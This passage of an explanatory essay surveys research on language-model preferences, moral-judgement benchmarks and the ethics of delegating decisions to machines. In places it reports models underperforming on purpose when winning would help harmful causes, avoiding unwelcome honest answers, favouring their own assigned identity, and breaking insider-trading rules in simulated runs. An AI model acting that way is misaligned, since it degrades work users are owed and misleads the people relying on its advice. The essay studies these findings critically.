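Another comparison makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers offered to fund harmful causes, which they chose because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. They compared this work with what the same models wrote when the competition had no sponsor or cause. After they removed outright refusals, the work for harmful causes won 40.5 per cent of all comparisons and 29.9 per cent of those for grant summaries.

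The models did worse work when winning would help a harmful cause, though nobody had asked them to and only the consequence of winning had changed. This complicates the claim that values don't affect how models work. It shows that a consequence can influence a model's work and that this setup can detect the influence. The finding that preferred outcomes don't improve the work therefore applies to the models' preference rankings and can't be extended to consequences in general.

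An important difference between the two comparisons is that, for three of the four subjects, even the lowest-ranked outcomes were lives saved, which few would call harmful. A model might treat harmful causes differently from acceptable ones without responding to finer differences among the acceptable ones. That would resemble a prohibition more than a utility function, in which every difference counts. Alternatively, training a model to refuse harmful requests might also make its writing more guarded when it doesn't refuse. The model would then have learned to react to certain words without weighing what the money would do. Placing the harmful causes in each model's own ranking, and then varying how harmful they are, would help distinguish these explanations.

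Developers may want a model to work equally well for outcomes it prefers and outcomes it prefers less. A professional translator can care far more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the effects of their preferences. If so, those effects could return in models with less of this training, or in situations where it is less clear what being helpful requires. They also consider the possibility that the preferences are only associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too shallow to affect much else.

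The appeal for good performance may also not have motivated the models in any human sense. It may instead have indicated what sort of text the user wanted. The reports on technical failures were about 66 words longer after the appeal, and the judges tended to favour longer reports.

A preference might affect which tasks a model takes on but not how well it does them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports strong and stable preferences in how models choose to spend their time, including an aversion to tedium that saving computation doesn't explain. It also reports that models avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Many of these preferences seem unintended by developers. An agent that can choose the order of a long list of jobs could neglect some because of such preferences, even if it did every job it started equally well.

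### Separating preferences from errors

A model's preferences may influence its conduct even when the two don't match well, because the model may also have false beliefs or plan badly. Suppose a system recommends an established treatment over a new vaccine. It may dislike gambling with lives, or it may want to save as many people as possible on average and think the vaccine will probably fail. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues address this by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision. They then work out how bad it would have to consider each possible result for its decisions to make sense.

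Games add a further difficulty, because a player's best move depends on what the others will do and on what happens in later rounds. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate a model's preferences and its planning errors together. They assume that a player values an action by the immediate change in utility it brings, plus the value of the best play from then on, multiplied by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1:

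value of an action = expected value of (immediate change in utility + δ × value of later rounds)

Suppose a player that cares only about its own catch can take three fish now and leave the pond empty, or take two now and two in the next round. If it gives the next round's catch full weight (δ = 1), restraint is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so it should take two. If δ is 0.4, restraint is worth only 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8, so it takes three. An observer who assumed that the player planned perfectly would have to explain taking three by a peculiar preference, such as wanting the pond to be empty. The estimates also allow for players who sometimes look only one step ahead, repeat their last move, choose inconsistently between good moves, or choose without regard to the values of the actions.

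Abels and colleagues used three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. In a collective-risk dilemma, they must together contribute enough to reduce the danger of a shared loss. In a common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a stock they can exhaust. The researchers gave the models 24 personas that put different weights on the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They also measured these priorities with 15 tests based on established methods from behavioural economics.

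Preferences estimated from the 15 tests did not consistently predict how the models played. A persona that puts the environment first may therefore express concern for it in a test and still behave differently in a game where protecting it costs the player money. But estimates from one game did help to predict choices in the others. Allowing for errors also gave better predictions of held-back choices than assuming perfect planning.

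These results suggest that some models' priorities carry over between similar situations, even when questionnaires fail to detect them. The results don't show what the models prefer without personas, because the researchers used personas to assign the priorities. The three games are also similar, so predicting behavior in one from behavior in another is easier than predicting how an agent will spend a real budget.

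Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone is not enough to identify both a goal and the errors made in pursuing it. This limit also applies to the method, which separates the two by assuming that players make only certain kinds of error. Its estimates depend on that assumption.

### What a coherent ranking shows

A coherent ranking of outcomes is useful because it summarizes a model's answers, helps researchers predict answers they haven't seen, and can expose a bias that no single answer would reveal. But coherence by itself is not a sign of preference. As a check on their method, Slama and colleagues asked their models to rank the same recipients alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. An alphabetical ranking is complete and has no cycles, so a utility function can represent it, but it doesn't show that a model prefers recipients whose names come earlier in the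 alphabet.

The internal evidence in *Utility Engineering* goes a little further. Mazeika and colleagues could partly predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and the predictions were better for larger models. This is evidence that larger models represent something like the ranking. Without an intervention like the one in the Othello experiment, though, it doesn't show that the models use the ranking, let alone that the ranking is a value of their own.

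Mazeika and colleagues changed the ranking of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it to give the answers of a citizens' assembly simulated by language models. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 41.7 to 79.6 per cent. But if rankings often fail to predict how well a model works or how it plays a game, a developer who corrects a model's ranking can't assume that those behaviours have improved too.

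A fitted ranking also depends on the setting. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the request presented the purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical need. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose hotel rooms for a user and calculated how much the models would pay for each feature. The models would generally pay more for a user on a business trip at the company's expense, and less for a student on a tight budget. An assistant should adapt in this way, so not every change of preference is incoherent. But the researchers had to exclude several smaller models, partly because these kept choosing the first room regardless of its features, which no user would want.

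Some of the gap between preference and conduct may arise because tests ask models about things that have little bearing on the conduct being measured. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that earlier studies of what models say about themselves relied on broad personality traits, which predict specific acts weakly even in people. They compare these traits with a measure of the intention to do a specific thing, which predicts human behaviour much better. The same point may apply to rankings of outcomes. A model's preference for saving people in one country over another is much more relevant to how it would distribute medical aid than to how well it translates from Chinese.

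The health authority would therefore learn more by testing its system on the kind of decision it will face than by asking it which state of the world it prefers. Officials could invent a few hundred regional budgets, use half of the system's recommendations to estimate how much weight it gives to total health and to fairness, and see whether those weights predict the other half. If the system will also spend the £50,000, they could let it run simulated campaigns and compare its spending with those weights. The system might recommend fairness to the villages in every reply and still spend nearly all the budget on reminders to people who live near the clinic stops.

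## How well language models judge moral cases

A model whose preferences guide its conduct may still have poor judgement. It might care about the villagers and misjudge what would help them, just as a loving father can give his son bad advice. A system might also weigh the health authority's three programmes well without caring about anyone, as a magistrate can reach fair verdicts in cases she doesn't care about.

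Good judgement about a moral case has at least four parts:

- *Noticing.* The system picks out the features that matter morally, such as a village having no doctor, from a file full of features that don't.
- *Weighing.* It gives each feature a reasonable importance and reaches a conclusion that fits.
- *Steadiness.* Its conclusion stays the same when only the wording changes, and responds when something relevant changes.
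- *Reasons.* The considerations it cites are the ones that produced the conclusion.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing tests for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgements. Such tests can't show which of the four parts a model has.

### Comparing models with people

In a 2024 "moral Turing test", the psychologist Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, some written by GPT-4 and some by people, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, also mention a 2025 study in which a model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

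These ratings measure how good an answer seems, and fluent writing probably raises them. Matching people's verdicts is not a much better standard. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes. The choice of people also matters. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of people elsewhere.

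### Noticing what matters

Test cases usually make it easier for a model to notice what matters morally, because they leave out irrelevant details and use verbs like "steal" and "save" that signal what is at stake. Kilov and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in 2025, with 12 cases each. Six models and some lay people listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 assessors in each experiment then compared pairs of responses.

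In the first experiment, which used published cases, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task. For the second, the researchers prepared unpublished cases, removed the morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay people at noticing these features. On this task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Bradley–Terry score, with the lay answers set at zero, fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35 in the second. This means assessors would prefer its answer to the lay answer about 53 per cent of the time on the published cases and 41 per cent on the new ones.

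Part of that fall could reflect better human answers. For each experiment, the researchers selected a separate set of lay responses, taking the best of several for each case. Professional philosophers, who joined the second experiment, did no better than lay people. Either their training doesn't help with everyday cases, or lay assessors don't recognise when it does.

An overlapping team reached a more hopeful conclusion a year later with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They repeated each case with a distraction, such as an emotional story before it, irrelevant details within it or an unrelated chat history. A separate network converted each list into a row of numbers representing its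 meaning, and the researchers scored how similar these rows were, with 1 as the closest match.

The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists stayed similar in meaning. The average similarity between a model's lists for the clean and distracting versions was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with a baseline of 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

That minimum is easy to beat, because two lists about the same case should resemble each other more than lists about different cases. The score also averages over features. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case, and nine reappear in the distracting version with a similarity of 0.9. If the tenth is missing and its closest match scores 0.6, the average is still 0.87, even if the missing feature should have decided the case. The 2026 team also acknowledges that a model could pass by giving the same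 generic list every time.

The emotional stories came from a study by Shaw and colleagues. According to Zhu and Lazar, that study found that emotional distractions can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. The two studies are compatible if a distracted model still identifies roughly the same features but weighs them differently.

### Weighing what matters

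*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a model's analysis as well as its verdict. Philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each of 1,000 dilemmas, with criteria such as whether an answer identifies the people affected. A language model then judged whether each answer met each criterion. Strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria, weighted by importance.

Zhu and Lazar dispute the pessimistic reading of these scores. They argue that an essay can't include every relevant point, so they asked the models to write marking schemes, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's schemes captured 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' content, while its essays had scored 70.9 per cent. The models also raised many points that the philosophers had left out.

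This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations are relevant, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2 per cent when it wrote marking schemes but scored only 54.4 for its essays. A model could list fairness and total health as relevant to the authority's budget and still be unable to judge sensibly how much each should count.

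Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. One model flagged criteria that didn't fit most good answers, as the benchmark's own rules require, and a second reviewed the proposed changes. The revision changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. But broader criteria are easier to meet even if the originals were fair. After the change, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9. Because the revised test doesn't separate these two models, it can't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro weighs considerations well.

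Neither version of the test includes essays by people, so, as Zhu and Lazar note, nobody can say whether a score of 60 per cent is better or worse than a person's.

### When only the wording changes

Consistency is easier to test than correctness because the test doesn't require agreement about the right answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

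In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for two biases. One is omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting. The other is a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded.

An invented dilemma shows the difference. A hospital's only ventilator is keeping alive a patient who has almost no chance of recovery. If the doctor moves it to a second patient, she will probably survive, but the first will die sooner. Someone could ask for advice in two ways:

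| Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|
| Should the doctor move the ventilator? | Move it | Leave it |
| Should the doctor leave the ventilator where it is? | Leave it | Move it |

Suppose one question asks whether to move a ventilator and another asks whether to leave it where it is. An adviser with a settled view will answer yes to one and no to the other. If a model instead answers "no" to each question 70 per cent of the time, it recommends moving the ventilator in 30 per cent of replies to the first question and 70 per cent of replies to the second, a difference of 40 percentage points due only to the wording.

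To test for omission bias, the researcher would keep the wording but change what happens if the doctor does nothing. In the new version, a technician will move the ventilator at noon unless the doctor stops him. The possible outcomes for the patients are the same as before, but an adviser who favours inaction will now let the ventilator go to the second patient.

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people but were more altruistic when self-interest conflicted with the common good. A second study, with 490 people, confirmed the omission bias. Cheung and colleagues also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, while people did not.

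The bias toward inaction is a less serious flaw than the sensitivity to wording. Many people believe that taking a ventilator away from a patient is worse than never giving him one, so a preference for inaction may be part of a defensible moral view. But no moral view makes the right treatment depend on whether the question contains "move" or "leave". The models tested were from the generation of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which companies have since replaced.

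More recent models have a similar weakness. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of simulated tasks with two defensible options. In one, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already declined an upgrade because of her budget. The others involve a leak at a chemical plant and a customer's question about a financial company's use of data. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, combined each with five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times.

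For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one scenario without changing the stakes changed how often the model took a given action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took the action almost every time under one wording and almost never under another.

The same models often responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96 per cent of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2 per cent when it was half the customer's monthly pension. Averaged over the five wordings, only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario showed marked reversals as the stakes rose. A model could be sensitive to both stakes and wording if it changes its decision at some level of stakes and the wording shifts that level. Rewording would then matter a great deal near that level and very little elsewhere,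 so the 99-point change would be a worst case rather than a typical one.

Libert and colleagues also measured decisiveness. If *p* is the share of runs in which a model takes a given action at one level of stakes, then

decisiveness = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

A model that chooses each of two actions half the time scores 0, and one that takes the same action 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 on the question about data. If the two options are on a par, a model that splits evenly may not have misjudged either. But two customers with the same question could get opposite treatment for no reason.

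Settings outside the text, such as temperature, can also affect what a model decides. In a separate test of insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of runs at a temperature of zero and 53.3 per cent at 0.6. Three other models refused at every temperature.

Libert and colleagues suggest from these results that agents based on language models are not yet the kind of thing that developers can meaningfully align with any values. Three scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and several models scored close to the maximum on the chemical leak. The results do show that a model that is steady in one kind of case may not be steady in another. Kimi K2.6, which had the best average, scored above 0.80 out of 1 in only one scenario.

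### Copied preferences and self-preference

Some biases may come from a tendency to copy whatever people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, the models read about several choices like people preferring 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger sum, so these choices don't suggest that people like Tenits better. The models still became biased towards the currency people had chosen.

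In another experiment, the models read research on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The papers described this as a bias, yet models that read about stronger loss aversion showed more of it. This may be partly because the researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided. The experiments show that models readily copy people's choices when the request describes them, but they are only indirect evidence that biases in training text have the same effect. Copying can't easily explain the models' tendency to answer "no", which the people in Cheung's study didn't share. Training models to refuse harmful requests might explain it better.

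A model can also reproduce a human pattern by a different route. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, the study in which cues of pleasure more than doubled the choice of premium products, the researchers tested an explanation of why people respond to such cues. Someone who sees jam as a treat is supposed to give more weight to quality and less to price:

value of a jar = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

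*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* varied prices and quality to estimate how each cue changed the models' sensitivity to both. Models became both more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price in only 26 per cent of model-cue combinations. Their purchases resembled people's, but they mostly reached them in a different way. Letting models reason before answering didn't reliably make them less sensitive to the cues, and sometimes made them more so.

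Models can also favour themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of competing models. On its public website, GPT-4o made 98 per cent of the matches in favour of "GPT" over "Gemini". Through the software interface that developers use, the figure was 53 per cent, close to chance. The researchers suspected that this version couldn't identify which model it was. The figure rose to 94 per cent when they added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2 per cent when they told it that it was Gemini.

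So the models' preference depended on the name they had been given, regardless of which company had built them. Mentioning a name wasn't enough to explain the effect, because telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often increased its preference for the rival. Lehr and colleagues also found that models favored job candidates and proposals for AI technology connected to their assigned identity.

The word-matching percentages don't show how much a real recommendation would change. Still, if the health authority asked its system which company's AI should schedule the mobile clinics, a line the officials never see could affect the advice. The officials could check for this by removing the companies' names from the bids, or by giving the system a different identity and asking again.

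### Competence or imitation

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a programme to test whether a model judges well or only sounds as if it does. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives organ transplant allocation as a case where people would need to know which of the two a model has.

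Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing a model's moral competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning in its training data, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral. And a system used around the world serves people with different moral views. They recommend adversarial tests to expose imitation, alongside confirmatory tests to look for positive evidence of competence.

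An adversarial test might describe an act that looks like a familiar wrong but lacks the feature that makes such acts wrong. For example, a nurse takes a sleeping patient's car keys and drives off in his car because he had asked her to move it before the car park closed. A model that had learned only what accounts of theft usually look like might condemn her. A confirmatory test could remove only the patient's request. A competent model should change its verdict and cite the missing permission.

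The experiments on wording already give some evidence about whether a model's stated reasons explain its recommendations. Suppose a model recommends the clinics under one wording and the screening under another, each time citing the villages' lack of doctors or the number of lives saved. Both versions included both facts, so those facts can't explain why the recommendation changed. The stated reasons may have played some part in each recommendation, but something the model didn't mention caused the change.

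Libert and colleagues also changed the facts of each dilemma so that one answer was clearly right. In the scenario about data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave customers specific details instead of only a link to the company's policy. Transcripts show it insisting on giving the details even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. If the model was being open to help the customer, it should have stopped. Its consistency looks like a principled commitment to openness, but its behavior didn't change when the reason for openness no longer applied.

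People learn morality partly by imitation, so learning by imitating human text would not count against a model's judgement if the model identified the right features in unfamiliar cases, ignored irrelevant ones and changed its verdict when the reasons changed. Freire and colleagues mention a stronger sense of moral competence that also requires motivation and concern for others, which no test of judgement could establish. Current models fall short of even the weaker sense, because their verdicts can depend heavily on wording.

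### When the comparison with people is fair

People show many of the same faults as language models. They favour inaction, and they are less willing to kill one person to save others when they must push him to his death than when the killing is more remote. *A moral Turing test* reports that older GPT-3.5 models showed the same difference. Defenders of AI judgement can reasonably say that critics compare models with an ideal judge who doesn't exist.

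This reply works only if someone has tested people on the same cases with the same changes. Cheung and colleagues did so, and the models did worse because they leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. Libert and colleagues tested no people, so their results show that models fail a reasonable standard, but not that people would do better. The 2025 comparison by Kilov and colleagues somewhat favoured people, because it used the best lay answer to each case.

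Comparing people and models fairly sometimes takes more than giving them identical questions. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave models the exact wording and options that people had seen in earlier studies, and pressed the models to choose when they declined to answer. It acknowledges that models may also favour an option because of its position or label. A fair test should therefore vary the order and labels of the options for both groups.

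Having fewer biases doesn't always lead to better decisions. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people rely on biases and mental shortcuts that often serve them well, and that one way to assess a bias is by how well it works in practice. For example, a doctor's reluctance to intervene may protect patients when she knows little about a new treatment.

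A comparison between human officials and a model should also cover all the decisions each would make. A hundred officials may have different biases, some of which will cancel out across a region. If they all send the same form to one model, any bias from the form's wording will affect every case in the same direction.

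## Which decisions may be handed to a machine

Even if a model judged cases better than any official, it would still be an open question whether to let it decide them. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* distinguishes a system's ability to act from its legitimate right to do so.

Delegating a decision means giving a person or system the authority to make it without case-by-case approval. The argument from competence supports letting people delegate decisions to machines, while the arguments from responsibility, legitimacy and laundering support limits on when they may do so.

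### Competence

1. Whoever makes a decision best should make it.
2. Whoever makes a decision most accurately makes it best.
3. Machines make some decisions more accurately than any available person.
4. So machines should make those decisions.

The argument for handing a decision to a machine is most persuasive where the alternative is poor. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias describes a system that detects lung-cancer cells, for use in places without a senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each result would defeat its purpose. Engin, Gordon and colleagues want to keep some decisions from machines altogether, but in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) even they say that a government fails the public if it declines a system that would materially improve people's lives.

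The second premise is the weak one, because accuracy can only be judged against an agreed standard. Suppose two cancer systems each test 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. System A misses 1 cancer and raises 90 false alarms, while system B misses 10 and raises 30. System B is right about 960 people and system A about only 909, but system A is better if a missed cancer is at least seven times as bad as a false alarm. The designers in Matthias's example chose to make missed cancers very unlikely and accept more false alarms. That was probably wise, but it was a judgement about what matters to patients.

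People can also measure the wrong thing accurately. In 2012 the Houston school district began using software called EVAAS to score teachers by their pupils' test results. In the first three years, the district removed between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective. Rubel, Castro and Pham report in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019) that the district defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. They consider this largely irrelevant, because a pupil's progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association said in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores.

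None of this shows that a person should decide instead. An official who applies a disputed standard has no better claim to accuracy than a machine that applies the same one. But we can't use accuracy to decide who should choose the standard.

### Responsibility

Matthias remarks in a footnote that a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't help to determine who is responsible when one fails. An accurate machine still makes some mistakes, and the second argument is about who answers for them:

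1. If a decision seriously harms someone, somebody must be answerable for it.
2. A person is answerable only for what she could sufficiently control.
3. Nobody sufficiently controls what a learning machine decides.
4. A machine can't be answerable itself.
5. So a learning machine must not make decisions that could seriously harm someone.

Matthias supplies the second and third premises. He thinks the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by telling her in the operating manual what to expect. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

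A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. He also imagines a toy robot that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then injures a child. Neither the manufacturer nor the owner could have predicted either event. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make some errors, so an error doesn't prove that anyone built the machine badly.

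Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm but nobody had enough control over its action to be fairly held responsible. He attributes the gap partly to the opacity of neural networks, so it can also arise with a language model that no longer learns. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies his idea to current AI agents and argues that an agent could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible.

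Matthias himself does not draw the conclusion in step 5. He thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines, and says that people must find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

One option is to hold the organisation that deploys the machine responsible for what it does. If a bakery's driver knocks down a cyclist during a delivery, the bakery usually has to pay, although no manager was driving. This is called vicarious liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points out that if the same rule covered AI agents, companies could not use a system's "autonomy" as an excuse. The study also explains why the rule matters to victims. Suppose a jury awards £100,000 and assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the AI system, which has no money. Unless the law makes somebody else pay that share, the victim gets only £60,000.

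This reply rejects the third premise, or at least its relevance. Nobody has complete control over an employee either. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes that organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it, which risks to accept and what evidence to keep. They therefore control the deployment, if not each decision, and that seems enough to make them pay for the harm. Some laws require no fault, such as the strict liability that the European Union will apply to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

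The comparison with employees has limits. The bakery's driver can also lose his licence, feel remorse and apologise, but there may be nobody to blame in that way when a company pays for its machine's mistake. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns that an organisation may profit from a system and escape liability because nobody can trace how the harm arose, or that blame may fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control. The law can reduce both risks by naming the liable party in advance. But preventing harm is much better than assigning liability afterwards, so *Accountability Asymmetry* also asks for preventive controls and records that people can review.

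The first premise is doubtful too, because human groups also have responsibility gaps. A committee can reach a decision by voting on several criteria without any one member being responsible for the result. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that such a procedure can avoid both gaps and the fragmentation of responsibility among its members only if one person dictates the outcome. Few people would abolish committees for this reason. The argument from responsibility is therefore a better case for requiring that somebody with enough money and control agree to answer for the machine than for banning delegation.

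### Legitimacy

A government could meet that condition by compensating everyone its machines harmed, but some people would still object to being governed by them. Their argument is about what makes public power rightful:

1. Some public decisions are rightful only if the people subject to them can hold the decision-maker to account.
2. Holding a decision-maker to account means being able to sanction, remove or overrule a person or institution that bears responsibility.
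3. A machine can't bear responsibility.
4. So a machine can't rightfully make those decisions, however good its results are.

In *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), Engin and Hand use the term "non-delegable core" for governing functions that must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, even if machines could perform them well. Their reason differs from Weizenbaum's, which was that computers lack the necessary wisdom, and it would still apply however much machines improved.

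Engin and colleagues list four kinds of decision in the core:

- decisions about fundamental rights
- uses of coercive power
- decisions with irreversible consequences
- decisions that need moral judgement in context, which nobody can fully specify in advance

For these decisions, they require a person to take part in deciding. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the result later isn't enough. They accept that auditors can inspect an algorithm, and that it may be more consistent and easier to challenge than a bureaucracy. But in their view, these advantages improve what the system does without providing anyone who answers for it, and having a second AI system check the first doesn't provide anyone either.

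They also claim that pressure to delegate grows as machines improve. Suppose an official reviewing a system's yes-or-no findings would be wrong about 10 per cent of them. If the system is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the system's error rate falls to 1 per cent, it will be right in about 92 per cent of their disagreements. An official who wants to avoid mistakes will tend to defer to the system, which Engin and colleagues call "delegation by another name". *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out that this can become hard to reverse, because once AI has replaced human expertise, a government may no longer have the skills to take the work back.

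The main example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. The government gradually removed human review, and hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful. It took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. This is good evidence that automation can obscure accountability. It is weaker evidence that capability creates pressure to delegate, since the system was not particularly capable. The desire to save money may create the same pressure.

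One objection is that people make the decision when they write the rules. If a council sets a £40 fine for overstaying in a parking space, the machine that issues the fine only applies the council's decision. Engin and colleagues reply that nobody can specify core decisions in advance. When a machine applies a principle to circumstances that the people who wrote it didn't foresee, those people haven't made the resulting decision. The health authority's choice of programme is a decision of this kind.

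The reply works for the fourth kind of decision on their list but not always for the other three. If a legislature completely specifies a coercive penalty, for example, the machine has no discretion over evaluation. Another difficulty is that a minister answers to parliament for thousands of civil servants' decisions she never sees, so she can be accountable without taking part in each one. Engin and colleagues can respond that some official did take part, and that officials can be questioned and dismissed. But if the minister's own responsibility is what makes the decisions legitimate, it is less clear why a machine couldn't do the official's part.

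### Laundering

Even where a person could answer for a decision, she may delegate it in order not to. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with criminals who hide the source of their money by mixing it with honest income. Their account supports a fourth argument:

1. Whoever is responsible for a decision owes an account of it to people with a legitimate interest.
2. Delegating the decision to a machine can hide that person's part in it and stop others from demanding the account.
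3. Hiding it is wrong even if the decision itself is right.
4. So nobody may delegate a decision to a machine in a way that hides their own part in it.

By their definition, a person launders her agency if she is morally responsible for some matter, gives a process a causal role in it, and credits the process with a quality such as neutrality or reliability. Doing this must also obscure how far she caused the result, so that she fails to account for it properly.

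They illustrate this with the head of a university department who wants to abolish phlogiston studies, an invented subject named after a discredited theory of fire. She could abolish it herself but wants to avoid the anger of the people who teach it. So she appoints a committee of people who she knows want to abolish it, and when the teachers complain, she says it was the committee's decision.

In a second version, the subject has so few supporters that any committee would vote to abolish it. The head wants the same result and can predict it just as well, but she appoints the committee because she believes the department should govern itself. This is honest delegation, in which she still owes her colleagues an explanation of why she set up the committee, but the committee makes the decision about the subject. In the first version, she also owes them an explanation of that decision, and the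 committee lets her avoid giving one.

Rubel and colleagues think the Houston school district laundered its agency. It told teachers it was dismissing them for being ineffective, but the scores couldn't establish that. The software's formula was secret, and the district had no way to detect or correct clerical errors in the scores. The district explained that changing one teacher's information would require paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and might change every other teacher's report. A court found that the district had violated the teachers' right to due process.

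Claiming a responsibility gap can also hide someone's responsibility for a decision. Suppose the maker of Matthias's toy robot sold it without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the company then said that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, it would draw attention away from its decision to sell the toy.

Critics can rightly object, as Rubel and colleagues acknowledge, that the argument isn't specific to machines, since a committee or a consultant serves the purpose just as well. The argument therefore rules out a way of delegating rather than a class of decisions. But language models may make laundering easier. The essayist JA Westenberg notes that someone can run a request seven times until the model gives the answer he wants, with no committee member there to leak it. An organisation could guard against this by keeping every request and reply and letting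 outsiders inspect them.

The two heads of department can also be hard to tell apart, because they differ mainly in their motives. Their colleagues could look at how each responds when challenged. An honest delegator can explain why she chose the process and what she expected from it, and she doesn't present its result as a surprise.

### Four decisions compared

Four features make some decisions safer to delegate than others. The table compares a parking fine, a loan refusal, a prison sentence and an order to kill an enemy fighter.

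| Decision | Can anyone reverse it? | What is at stake? | Do people agree on the objective? | Can the person appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Yes, with a refund | A small sum of money | Mostly | Yes |
| Loan refusal | Partly, though the house may be gone | Fair access to credit | Partly | Yes, if the lender gives its reasons |
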